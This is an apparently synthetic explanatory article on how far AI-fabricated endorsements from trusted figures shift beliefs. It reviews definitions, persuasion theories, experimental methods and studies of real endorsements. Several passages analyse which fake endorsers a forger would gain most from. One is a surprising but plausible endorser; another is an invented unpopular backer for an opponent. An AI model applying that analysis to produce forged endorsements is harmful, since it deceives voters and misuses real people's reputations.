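# Synthetic endorsements from trusted figures: how far they shift beliefs and how to measure the risk from AI

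## What a synthetic endorsement is and how its effect is measured

An endorsement is a public statement or display of support by an identifiable person or group for a candidate, policy, product or behaviour. A synthetic endorsement is text, an image, a voice recording or a video that somebody made with artificial intelligence to show an endorsement the named endorser never gave. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump shared an AI-made picture of the singer Taylor Swift urging people to vote for him, though she had not endorsed him. Advertisers and campaigns have sought, paid for and occasionally invented celebrity endorsements for generations. Generative AI makes fake endorsements cheap to produce and lifelike, which raises the question of how many people they would influence, and by how much.

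The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interprets the law on deceptive advertising in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). Under the guides, a famous golfer who hits practice drives in a commercial endorses the golf ball, even without speaking. The test is whether consumers are likely to believe that a message reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A racing driver who praises a tyre counts as an endorser, because viewers know the driver from racing, but an announcer whom viewers know only as the company's spokesperson does not. Fake positive reviews also count, because the endorser need only "appear to be" a person, group or institution. The definition excludes a dog owner who praises a brand of food online without any link to its maker. It also covers only products, services and companies, so research on voting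 and health needs the wider definition above.

### Discrediting fakes, parodies and licensed doubles

People tend to call all of this material "deepfakes", but the word's meaning varies. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) lists meanings ranging from non-consensual images of real people to everything that generative AI produces. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, uses a narrower legal definition, which covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition applies even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Below, "deepfake" means AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. An invented written quotation can therefore be a synthetic endorsement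 without being a deepfake.

The deepfake most people picture is one that discredits its target, such as a fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe. A synthetic endorsement instead relies on the target's good reputation to promote something else. Existing counts do not separate the two cleanly. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by realism and by whether they flattered or damaged the person shown. Realistic and damaging fakes made up 11.6%, realistic and flattering ones 10.1%, and the rest were visibly unreal. The survey study *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) similarly separates self-promotional from negative deepfakes. But a fake video of a politician giving a fine speech and one of a film star praising the politician are both "positive",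 and only the second is a synthetic endorsement. The database behind Wack and colleagues' sample, which *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) introduced, also records each fake's apparent goal, from satire to political interference. This helps, but the goal does not identify whose reputation the maker used.

A labelled parody depends on the audience knowing that the person never said it. The European Commission allows evidently satirical work a lighter form of disclosure that does not spoil the joke, but if the audience might be unsure, the ordinary labelling duty applies. Someone who crops out the label and reposts the clip to strangers turns the parody into a synthetic endorsement. The Commission does not expect the original publisher to anticipate sharing beyond the reasonably foreseeable audience.

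Licensed digital doubles are AI replicas that the real person has approved. Consent does not seem to remove the duty to label them, since the Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff. For persuasion, it matters more that the endorser stands behind the words, but a person who licenses their face has not approved everything the double later says. The FTC lets advertisers keep using a celebrity's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe the celebrity still holds the view, and a manufacturer that changes a paint's formula must check that a contractor who praised the paint still endorses it. By that standard, a double that praises a product the real person has never heard of is a synthetic endorsement, even if the contract allows it.

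### Quotation, image, voice and video

The four forms differ in how they show who the person is. An invented quotation includes only a name. Readers could check it against what the person has published, though probably few do. An image adds the face and needs no words. A singer pictured in a campaign T-shirt, for example, appears to endorse the campaign. A cloned voice can be used in a phone call, where the listener has no picture to inspect. Video combines face, voice and words. The European Commission gives as examples the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and an AI-made celebrity influencer in an advertisement.

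Video is the most realistic of these formats, but whether it persuades best has to be tested. It might not, because a plain quotation has no odd lip movements for a suspicious reader to notice.

### Why a name might move a belief

One account treats the endorser as an information shortcut. Most voters will never study a candidate's record, but if a union that shares their interests has studied it and approves, they can rely on the union's judgment. The economists Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, review formal models of this kind. In some, an endorsement reveals where a candidate stands on policy, and in others it signals "valence", meaning personal qualities unrelated to policy. In both cases, an endorsement that everybody expected gives voters little new information. Garthwaite and Moore cite a study by Chiang and Knight (2011) in which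 newspaper endorsements swayed readers when they departed from the paper's expected line. A forger therefore has an advantage over a real newspaper, which can surprise its readers only occasionally, because the forger can choose the most surprising endorser that people would still believe.

The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale developed a second account, source credibility, in the early 1950s. They divided credibility into expertise (whether the source knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source would tell it). This account overlaps with the shortcut idea, but a voter using a shortcut treats the endorsement itself as evidence, while credibility changes how much weight people give to the claims in the message, as when a doctor's name on a leaflet makes its statements about side effects more believable.

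The remaining account is that people want to agree with those they like. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that people find certain combinations of likes and dislikes uncomfortable. His balance theory considers three relations: how a person feels about the endorser, how the endorser feels about the object, and how the person feels about the object. Each is positive or negative, and the triad is balanced when the product of the three signs is positive. A fan (+) who learns that a favourite singer backs a candidate (+) reaches balance by liking the candidate (+). If the fan detests the candidate, the product is negative, and the fan can restore balance by warming to the candidate, cooling towards the singer, or deciding that the singer never made the endorsement. Some fans therefore have a motive to dismiss a genuine endorsement as fake, while people who already like both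 the singer and the candidate have no motive to check a forged one.

| Account | Disliked endorser | Unfamiliar object | Suspected fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information shortcut | Backlash if the endorser wants the opposite of what the audience wants; possibly still useful as a sign of quality | Large effect, because the audience knows little else | Effect shrinks in proportion to the doubt |
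| Source credibility | Little effect if the audience distrusts the endorser; dislike alone matters less | Large effect if the endorser has relevant expertise | Effect falls towards that of the same message unsigned, or lower |
| Balance theory | Backlash | Large effect, because no settled feeling stands in the way | Pressure to agree disappears once the audience rejects the link |

All three accounts predict larger effects for unfamiliar objects, so finding that endorsements do more for unknown brands or candidates doesn't help distinguish among them. Evidence on disliked endorsers is more useful. In a field experiment by Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009), described by Garthwaite and Moore, Pennsylvania voters learned that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates for the statehouse, and Republican votes for those candidates fell. When an endorsement moves people away from the endorsed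 position like this, the effect is called backlash. The shortcut account and balance theory both predict it, but credibility alone doesn't easily explain it, since a distrusted source should simply fail to persuade.

It is harder to determine how a synthetic endorsement's effect changes when people suspect it is fake. Wack and colleagues found Trump supporters sharing AI pictures featuring P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that the authorities had euthanised. They point out that a voter can associate the squirrel warmly with the candidate without believing that it supported him. If liking for the squirrel can transfer to the candidate this way, a fake endorsement might keep some effect even after it is exposed. But this is conjecture, and they did not measure whether the pictures changed anyone's mind.

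### Measuring the effect

Asking people whether an endorsement would sway them does not measure its effect well. When the television host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama in 2007, 69% of respondents in a Pew poll said it would not affect their own vote, yet 60% thought it would help him. Comparing people who heard an endorsement with people who did not is little better. Union members who vote for the union's candidate may have preferred that candidate all along, a problem Garthwaite and Moore find in earlier studies.

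Random assignment avoids this problem. A computer randomly assigns people to see the endorsement or not, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome among people assigned to see the endorsement minus the mean among those assigned not to. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report the effect in percentage points. A rise in support from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%.

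A hypothetical experiment shows how to separate the endorser's effect from the message's. Researchers take 3,000 adults in a state that will soon vote on a bond to repair bridges and randomly split them into three groups of 1,000.

| What the group reads | Support for the bond |
| --- | --- |
| Something unrelated | 40% |
| A short argument for the bond, unsigned | 44% |
| The same argument under the name and photograph of a popular former governor | 47% |

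The message effect is 44 − 40 = 4 points. The endorser effect, the change from adding an endorser to otherwise identical content, is 47 − 44 = 3 points. Without the unsigned group, all 7 points would have appeared to come from the governor. The unsigned version may still be the wrong baseline, because any name and face might help a little. Adding a group that reads the argument under an unknown resident's name would isolate the effect of the governor's fame. If the governor never wrote the argument, a forger gains the 3 points by using the governor's name, as long as readers believe the endorsement is real.

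These estimates are also noisy. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is √[p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂], or about 2.2 points here. The 95% confidence interval for the endorser effect therefore runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes zero. The interval for the combined 7-point effect runs from 2.7 to 11.3 and excludes zero. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval for the endorser effect would narrow to between 1.6 and 4.4. Experiments large enough to detect the combined effect of a message and its endorser are often too small to detect the endorser's effect alone.

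Studies use different scales, so reviewers often convert results into a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Support for the bond has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the governor's 3-point effect is a *d* of 0.06. On a 0-to-100 rating scale with a standard deviation of 25, the same 3 points would be a *d* of 0.12.

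An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different subgroups. Suppose half the sample belongs to the governor's party and moves 8 points towards the bond, while the other half moves 2 points away. The mean is still 3 points towards it. Estimating the effect in each subgroup reveals the backlash, but measuring the difference between subgroups precisely requires a larger sample. With two equal subgroups, the standard error of that difference is about twice that of the overall effect, so matching the overall effect's precision takes four times as many people.

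In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. The labels changed beliefs about who had written the text. The AI label and no label differed in persuasion by 0.11 on the outcome measure, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any large average effect is unlikely. The researchers then tested five background characteristics and found that older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one (−3.13, interval −5.80 to −0.46). Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The adjusted p-value was 0.044, just under the 5% threshold. The messages were also anonymous policy arguments, which rely little on the authority of a source, so the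 result does not establish that a forged celebrity endorsement would be equally persuasive with a label.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Most such experiments use forced exposure, meaning that participants must view the message. Outside the laboratory, people may never encounter it. In the political scientist John Zaller's influential 1992 theory of public opinion, a person must receive a message, meaning encounter and understand it, before they can accept it. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* explains that, in this theory, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they have enough context to notice the conflict. Researchers can study the two steps separately. *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory on Canada's 1988 free-trade election, examines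 who received the parties' messages and then who accepted them.

The two rules have opposite effects as engagement rises. Highly engaged people receive nearly every message but reject those that don't suit them, while the least engaged would accept many messages but miss most of them. The largest changes may therefore occur among people in the middle. A source cue is information about who stands behind a message, as distinct from what it argues. It helps people decide whether to resist the message, so a forged cue can corrupt that decision. Conservatives may accept a message they would normally reject if it carries the name of a conservative they admire. The people misled would include attentive ones who know what that person usually stands for.

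A forced-exposure result needs two adjustments before it applies to a whole electorate. It must be multiplied by the share of people who receive the message and by a field discount, the fraction of the effect assumed to survive outside the study, where people skim and scroll past. In the governor example, where the effect was 3 points, if one voter in five sees the item and half the effect survives, support rises by 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, or 3,000 people in an electorate of a million. Reach can easily limit the total effect more than persuasiveness does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a study of political persuasion by chatbots, concluded that the threat was small at the time because it was difficult to expose voters at scale. That difficulty may be smaller for synthetic endorsements, since a picture of a celebrity takes only a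 second to see and a famous face may attract attention.

In the last step of Zaller's full model, sampling, people answer a survey by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come most easily. A questionnaire given straight after a fake endorsement therefore measures its effect when the endorsement is easiest to recall. A more serious problem is that an endorsement that shifts what people tell a pollster about a policy may shift far fewer votes. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, writes that many citizens do take their positions from figures they trust, who may include the singer Bono or the radio host Rush Limbaugh as well as party leaders. But he cites research by Gabriel Lenz, which found that partisans give these borrowed opinions little weight when they choose whom to support.

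## Natural experiments: votes, sales and share prices after real endorsements

Votes, donations and purchases show what people did, often months after they heard an endorsement, so they avoid some of the weaknesses of a questionnaire. But celebrities do not pick candidates at random. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to an endorsement more than others, for reasons unrelated to how those people would otherwise have voted or shopped. Garthwaite and Moore found one in the 2008 Democratic presidential primaries. To their knowledge, their study was the first to try to estimate a celebrity's effect on votes.

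### Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama

Earlier studies of union endorsements, including one of the 1984 Democratic caucuses, could not separate the endorsement's effect from members' existing preferences. Winfrey's endorsement of Obama on 1 May 2007 offered a way to avoid this problem. Her talk show had aired nationally since 1986, but she had never endorsed a candidate for office before, so her fans had not chosen her for her political endorsements. Garthwaite and Moore estimated how many fans lived in each county from the circulation of *O, The Oprah Magazine* in 2005, a year before she first publicly mentioned a preference for Obama. If the endorsement worked, Obama should have done better than expected where the magazine sold well.

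They fitted the following model to results from 2,610 counties, where *s* is Obama's share of the vote:

ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = *k* × (copies per adult) + controls + state effect + error

The controls include race, sex, age, education, income, house prices and unemployment. The state effect limits the comparison to counties within the same state, and another control covers the Chicago area, where both Winfrey and Obama had local followings. In states that held primaries, 10% higher magazine circulation was associated with a vote share for Obama about 0.34 percentage points higher, or 68 votes in a county with 20,000 primary voters. In caucus states, the increase was 0.63 points. Garthwaite and Moore then replaced magazine circulation with the extra sales of seven books after Winfrey chose them for her book club, measured across 87 market areas. This measure also predicted a higher vote share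 for Obama, but with so few areas they could not restrict the comparison to places within the same state.

To get a national total, they compared the vote the model predicted with and without the endorsement. The difference was 1,015,559 votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 423,123 to 1,596,995. Obama beat Hillary Clinton by only 278,966 votes in the states they studied, so even the bottom of the interval exceeds the winning margin. (The sample omits five states, including Texas and Michigan, and delegates rather than the popular vote decide the nomination.)

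The seven-digit total is less precise than it looks. When the study first appeared in 2008, Penn, in *U. Maryland Students' Study*, reported that the CNN analyst Bill Schneider had called the figure "a little absurd" and that Moore himself put less weight on it than on the general finding. A rough calculation shows where it comes from. If 10% of circulation corresponds to 0.34 points, all of it corresponds to about 3.4 points, and 3.4% of the 33.4 million votes in the sample is about 1.1 million. The total therefore assumes that a pattern seen among counties with somewhat more or fewer readers would hold in a hypothetical country with none. The confidence interval accounts for statistical noise but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

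### What could still confound the result

The main worry is that counties with many Winfrey fans would have favoured Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore ran several falsification tests, which look for an "effect" where the endorsement cannot have had one. The table gives the change in vote share, in percentage points, associated with one extra copy of the magazine per 100 adults. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

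| Election | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obama, 2008, all primary states | 3.1 | 1.3 to 4.9 |
| The same, controlling for the magazines *Self* and *People* | 5.0 | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| Obama, 2008, Illinois only | 1.0 | −4.7 to 6.7 |
| Obama, 2004 Senate primary, Illinois | −10.9 | −40.1 to 18.4 |
| Democrats, US Senate elections, 2002–2006 | −6.0 | −15.2 to 3.2 |

The 2004 Illinois primary is the most natural test, since Obama ran in it before the endorsement, but with only 102 counties it is close to useless. Its interval is wide enough to include a pre-existing link several times as large as the main result, and even the 2008 effect is not detectable in Illinois alone. The Senate elections provide much more data, and their estimate has the opposite sign, which is reassuring, although the interval still just includes 3.1. Magazine circulation also did not predict how liberally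 a district's member of Congress voted. Both this test and the Senate one are limited because they compare left with right, while primary voters were choosing between two Democrats. A county could be no more liberal than its neighbours and still prefer Obama to Clinton.

The comparison with other magazines addresses that choice more directly. *Self* and *People* had readers similar to Winfrey's, and *Self* had repeatedly named Clinton one of America's most inspirational women. Obama did worse where *Self* sold well. This suggests that areas with many such readers would have leaned towards Clinton without the endorsement, so the main estimate may be too low. Adding two magazines as controls raised the estimate by 60%, so it depends heavily on which controls are included.

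The turnout result is harder to accept. Garthwaite and Moore estimate that the endorsement brought out 2,196,300 additional voters, about twice the number of votes it gained for Obama. They suggest that fans took their spouses along, or that Winfrey's involvement persuaded people that voting mattered. That may be so, but it would be odd for an endorsement of Obama to bring out so many people who then voted for someone else. Another explanation is that the magazine's readers lived in places where political interest rose more than usual in 2008. Controlling for 2004 turnout, as the model does, wouldn't capture that change.

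Donations provide a better check because they arrived before and after the endorsement, so each county can be compared with itself. Garthwaite and Moore counted weekly donations of $200 or more in 299 large counties. In the 5% of counties with the highest circulation, average donations to Obama exceeded those elsewhere in 7 of the 12 weeks before the endorsement and in all 12 weeks after it. Using the top quarter of counties, they estimate about 0.28 additional donors per county per week, with no significant change for the Republicans John McCain and Mitt Romney. When they split the counties at the median, the effect disappeared. They had expected to find it only where fans were concentrated, since donating takes more commitment than voting. This explanation is plausible, but it also conveniently justifies preferring the cut-offs that showed an effect. The top 5% of counties had an estimated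 0.46 more donors for Obama and 0.33 more for Romney, and both estimates are noisy.

The endorsement probably gained Obama votes, but the number is very uncertain. Even an exact count would not show what voters came to believe. A fan might have concluded that Obama was honest, wanted to side with Winfrey, or just noticed a candidate who had been a senator for two years. The donations are even weaker evidence of persuasion, since a $200 cheque may come from someone who already supported Obama and needed only a prompt to give.

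An effect was also easier to find in this case because it was Winfrey's first endorsement, the press covered it heavily, and the leading candidates had similar policies. Garthwaite and Moore write that the estimate is likely an upper bound for a celebrity. When Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite argued in Northwestern University's *Northwestern expert assesses impact of Oprah's DNC appearance, celebrity endorsement* that any effect would come mainly from higher turnout, because few voters would switch between candidates as different as Harris and Trump. The bound also applies to the total number of votes, much of which reflects the size of Winfrey's audience. One million votes is about 6% of the 16 million people who read each issue of her magazine. The Winfrey data don't rule out that a less famous figure could move a similar share of a much smaller following.

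### Why surprising endorsements carry more information

Newspapers publish their endorsements on known dates, so researchers can compare a newspaper's readers just before and just after. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) does this for the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, using daily surveys of 32,014 people who named the newspaper they read most. About 12% of respondents answered after their newspaper had endorsed a candidate.

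They start from a model in which readers are rational and newspapers have imperfect information about which candidate is better. Each paper has a threshold for endorsing a candidate, so a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat unless its information strongly favours the Republican. Readers know the paper's leaning and see its endorsement, but not the information behind it. If a left-leaning paper backs the Democrat, they learn only that the Republican did not look much better, but if it backs the Republican, they learn that the evidence was strong enough to overcome the paper's bias.

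If the information follows a normal distribution, the amount readers learn is proportional to φ(*z*)/π. π is the probability that readers gave this endorsement in advance, *z* is the point on the normal curve with probability π above it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. The ratio is about 0.2 for an endorsement that readers thought 90% likely and about 1.8, nine times as much, for one they thought 10% likely. The predictable endorsement is also nine times as likely, so the two effects cancel out on average. A biased newspaper therefore cannot systematically push such readers towards its own side.

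To test this, Chiang and Knight estimated each paper's probability of endorsing each candidate from its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. By their estimates, *The New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, and its endorsement moved 0.5% of its readers. *The Denver Post* had a 35% chance of endorsing Gore and moved 3.1%, while the *Chicago Sun-Times* surprised its readers by endorsing George W. Bush and moved 2.7%. They calculated these figures by applying one coefficient to all the papers, rather than measuring each paper's effect separately. When they ignored surprise and estimated one average effect for every endorsement, it was small and statistically insignificant, and when they included both the average effect and surprise in the model, only surprise mattered.

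The result is fairly consistent but not strong. It weakens to borderline significance when each newspaper's readers are allowed their own trend over the campaign, and when the two elections are estimated separately, it is significant in 2004 but not in 2000. A candidate's visit could also win over a city's voters and its newspaper in the same week. However, 45% of the newspapers checked endorsed on the same Sunday before the election in both years, as expected if they followed a calendar rather than reacting to events.

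Moderate readers and people who followed politics closely responded more than the sample as a whole, while people who did not follow politics closely barely responded. This fits Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The outcome was respondents' stated vote choice, usually only days after the endorsement. This is closer to a belief than a county's vote total is, because it comes from individuals, but it does not show how long the change lasted.

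Surprise may also have helped Winfrey's endorsement. Garthwaite and Moore quote a political scientist who expected Winfrey's television audience, which included many older women, to prefer Clinton. Winfrey had also never endorsed a candidate before, so viewers couldn't dismiss her choice as routine.

A forger can choose to fake only surprising endorsements, so the effects no longer cancel out, but a very surprising endorsement also looks fake. A simple extension of Chiang and Knight's model combines these two effects. Suppose readers think there is a 5% chance that somebody would fake a given endorsement and a 10% chance that the endorser would really make it. The endorsement is then twice as likely to be genuine as fake, so a rational reader's beliefs shift two-thirds as far as they would if the endorsement were known to be genuine.

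| Chance the endorser would really do this | Shift if readers are certain it is genuine | Shift if readers allow a 5% chance of a fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 5.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 1% | 7.7 points | 1.3 points |

The bottom two rows cover endorsements much more surprising than the newspaper examples above, so the exact numbers should not be taken seriously, but the overall pattern is more informative. The most useful endorser for a forger is somebody who probably wouldn't endorse the candidate but conceivably might, such as a moderate politician from the other party. If readers never consider that an endorsement could be fake, the middle column applies and the forger gains most from the least likely endorser available. As readers become more suspicious, the best choice shifts towards endorsers whose support would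 surprise nobody, and the possible gain shrinks.

### Books, golf balls and share prices

Winfrey's effect on book sales was far larger than her effect on votes. *Anna Karenina* sold about 12,000 copies in the 12 weeks before she selected it for her book club in 2004 and about 643,000 in the 12 weeks after. Sidney Poitier's memoir *The Measure of a Man* went from fewer than 1,000 copies to 866,000. These ratios are high partly because the books had been selling few copies. Even after allowing for the quarter of the market that the sales data don't cover, the number of people who bought *Anna Karenina* was roughly a tenth of the show's 8 million daily viewers.

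Book club choices make a good natural experiment because publishers couldn't influence them or predict their timing. *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements* (Garthwaite, 2014) analysed the 25 titles that Winfrey selected between 2001 and 2011. Sales peaked at about 6,000% above their earlier level in the week after the announcement and were still clearly higher more than six months later. The *Today* show's less famous book club also produced large increases, so the effect was not unique to Winfrey.

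Buying a novel is weak evidence of a changed belief. Most viewers had probably never considered whether to read *Anna Karenina*, and Winfrey may simply have brought it to their attention or given them a group to read it with. Two of Garthwaite's findings suggest that her endorsement did more than this. Sales of other books by the same authors also rose, although the club did not discuss them, which suggests that readers had learned something about the author. And the club mostly shifted purchases between books instead of attracting new readers. Sales of romances, mysteries and action novels fell, even though the classics Winfrey chose required nearly four more years of education to read. An earlier version of the study put the fall in total adult fiction sales at 2.5% over 12 weeks, according to Quill and Quire's *Did Oprah's endorsement hurt book sales?*, but in the 2014 article Garthwaite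 treats the evidence for an overall decline as only suggestive. Many viewers thus bought a more demanding book than they would have without Winfrey's endorsement. But they risked only the price of a paperback and some evenings, and few had a settled opinion to give up, whereas a voter who already dislikes a candidate is much harder to persuade.

Sales data for ordinary paid endorsements are hard to obtain, so many researchers have used share prices instead. In an event study, they compare a company's share price on the day of some news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. In *The Economic Worth of Celebrity Endorsers* (1995), Agrawal and Kamakura applied this method to 110 announcements of celebrity contracts and found a small positive effect, averaging 0.44% on the day of the announcement. Later results are mixed. *Athlete endorsement contracts*, a study of 148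 deals with athletes who were not global superstars, found no significant effect on average, although deals with golfers raised share prices.

Share prices reflect consumers' beliefs only indirectly, through investors' guesses about what other people will buy. Investors may also have expected the deal before the company announced it, or read it as a sign that the company had money to spend. The price movement is also net of costs, so if a star charges about as much as the endorsement is worth, the share price should not move even if the advertisement persuades many customers. Forgers pay no fee, so share prices may understate what a persuasive fake would be worth to them.

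Elberse and Verleun (2012), in *The Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, examined sales as well as share prices, using data on 178 athletes and 95 companies. Signing an athlete was associated with higher sales, in absolute terms and relative to competing brands. Partnerships between leading brands and leading athletes paid off most. Sales and share prices also jumped after each major achievement by the athlete, though the effect on sales diminished over time. Garthwaite criticizes this kind of research because companies choose when to hire a celebrity. A company might sign one because sales are already growing and it has cash to invest, or because sales are falling and it needs help, so the estimates could be biased in either direction.

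The jumps after an athlete's victories are more convincing, since a sponsor cannot schedule them. *Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements* (Chung, Derdenger and Srinivasan, 2013) compared monthly sales of Nike golf balls with unpredictable changes in Tiger Woods's performance and found substantial effects. But a golfer who wins with a particular ball also shows that it works. Buyers may have been responding to the victory more than to Woods's recommendation, which is all a forged testimonial would supply.

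## Survey experiments on endorsements of candidates

It is hard to tell from real endorsements whether the endorsement helped a candidate win or the endorser chose someone who was already likely to win. *Who Decides?* shows that in the 2022 Republican primaries, the candidates Donald Trump endorsed were already ahead of their rivals in fundraising, Fox News appearances and polls. Survey experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. Some researchers also invent the endorsement, which makes the experiment a reasonable test of a forged quotation's effect, provided participants believe the endorsement is real.

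### Celebrities

David Jackson, Anthony Nownes and Thomas Norton tested Taylor Swift's influence on a policy rather than a candidate. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 770 students at a large Midwestern university. One group read that parents and teachers should have an equal say in choosing books for high school libraries, and the other read that Swift believed this. The difference between the groups is the endorser effect. Dolan (2024), in *Taylor Swift's political endorsement*, reports the results:

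| Response | Statement alone | Attributed to Swift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagree | 46.9% | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| Agree | 35.8% | 36.8% |

Disagreement fell by seven points, but nearly all of the change went to the neutral answer. Some students may have been unconvinced but reluctant to contradict Swift. Scoring disagreement, neutrality and agreement as −1, 0 and 1 gives a standardised effect of about 0.09. Assuming the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in disagreement runs from roughly 0 to 14 points. Jackson had expected a larger effect, and thinks it would have looked stronger if the survey had taken account of how students felt about Swift. That is plausible, since Americans are now divided by party and sex in how they feel about her. Fortune (2026) describes research in which young women loved Swift and young men did not.

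Endorsements of famous candidates have done even less. On 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election, the market research company Grow Progress tested nine real celebrity endorsements on 4,023 adults. According to Marketing Brew's *Why bother with celebrity endorsements?*, five of the six endorsements of Kamala Harris had no measurable effect on opinions of her, and Beyoncé's made them worse. The singer Jason Aldean and the television host Dr. Phil seemed to push people away from Trump, and participants who watched Dr. Phil were seven points less likely to view Trump favourably. Most people had already heard about both candidates for months, and a celebrity's speech told them little new.

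### Politicians in primaries and general elections

Candidates in a primary share a party, so voters cannot use the party label to choose between them. An endorsement might matter more there, especially if voters know little else about the candidates. *How much is a Trump endorsement worth?* (2025) examines this with an experiment on Georgia's May 2022 Republican primary. The researchers told randomly chosen voters about Trump's endorsements. They included several races so that they could compare famous and obscure candidates in the same state.

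The effect of Trump's endorsements depended mainly on how prominent the race was. Capitol Beat's *UGA poll finds Trump endorsements could have greatest effect* (2022) describes a race further down the ballot in which Trump had endorsed a candidate named Witt. When voters learned this, support for one rival fell from 10.6% to 7.2% and for another from 9.6% to 4.5%. Trump's endorsement made less difference in the contest for governor because most voters had already decided. Consistent with this, Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist who studies newspaper endorsements, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that one of the main things to ask about any endorsement is what its audience already knows.

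In a general election, voters can rely on the party label, and the audience includes people who dislike the endorser. In *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem asked 1,346 American adults in October 2022 to imagine voting for Congress. The Republican nominee was an invented 56-year-old named Terry Mitchell. One group read that Trump had given Mitchell a "complete and total endorsement", another read that Trump would not endorse him, and a third read nothing about Trump. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for Mitchell. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the effects multiplied by 100. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the group sizes.

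| Participants | Effect of Trump's endorsement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −4 | −8.5 to 0.5 |
| Democrats | −11 | −17 to −5 |
| Republicans | +5 | −2 to 12 |
| Independents | −1 | −10 to 8 |

Only the effect on Democrats is clearly different from zero. Telling people that Trump would *not* endorse Mitchell had almost no effect on anyone.

Blatte and colleagues also varied Mitchell's policies. Half the participants read that Mitchell wanted lower taxes and less government involvement in health care, as a typical Republican would, and the other half read that Mitchell held the opposite views. Among Republicans, Trump's endorsement raised support for the unorthodox Mitchell by 11 points but added nothing for the orthodox one. Republicans may have needed reassurance only about the candidate whose policies worried them, which could explain the difference. But each combination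 of policy and endorsement had only about 80 Republicans, so the gap between 11 and zero could easily be chance.

A 2026 Politico survey found a stronger version of the same pattern. According to Liberty Nation's *The Flip Side of a Trump Endorsement*, participants had to choose between two hypothetical House candidates, one Trump supported and one he opposed. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 were 22% more likely to choose his candidate, while Harris voters were 55% less likely to. These figures are not comparable with Blatte and colleagues' results, because the choice was forced and Trump's opposition to the other candidate made the contrast sharper.

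In Arceneaux and Kolodny's Pennsylvania field experiment, a liberal group's endorsement made Republicans less likely to vote for two Democratic statehouse candidates, which suggests that the backlash also occurs in real campaigns. The group had canvassed its core supporters and Republicans it thought might vote for a Democrat. Many voters know little about statehouse candidates, and these Republicans apparently inferred from the endorsement that the candidates were more liberal than they had assumed. Endorsements therefore have more influence in obscure races, but that influence can help or hurt the candidate.

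A forger could therefore also invent an unpopular supporter for the opponent, rather than a popular one for the candidate they favour. A fake endorsement from a radical group might lose a moderate candidate votes from the other party, and voters who already suspect the candidate of radicalism would have little reason to check it. The forger would gain only from people who would otherwise have considered voting for the opponent. In the Mitchell experiment, Democrats' average rating was only 0.34 out of 1, so much of the backlash probably came from people who would never have voted for Mitchell.

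### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested the effect of the endorsement on 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot of the original, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The summary included *Nature*'s criticism of Trump's response to the pandemic, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the argument and the endorser.

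Even so, the study found little persuasion. Zhang asked whether Biden or Trump would have handled the pandemic better in 2020, which would be handling it better in 2021, and which made better use of scientific knowledge. For supporters of either candidate, the confidence intervals ruled out a shift towards Biden of more than 0.12 standard deviations. In the comparison group, Biden and Trump supporters differed by at least 1.6 standard deviations on each question, so even a shift of 0.12 would close only about 7% of that gap.

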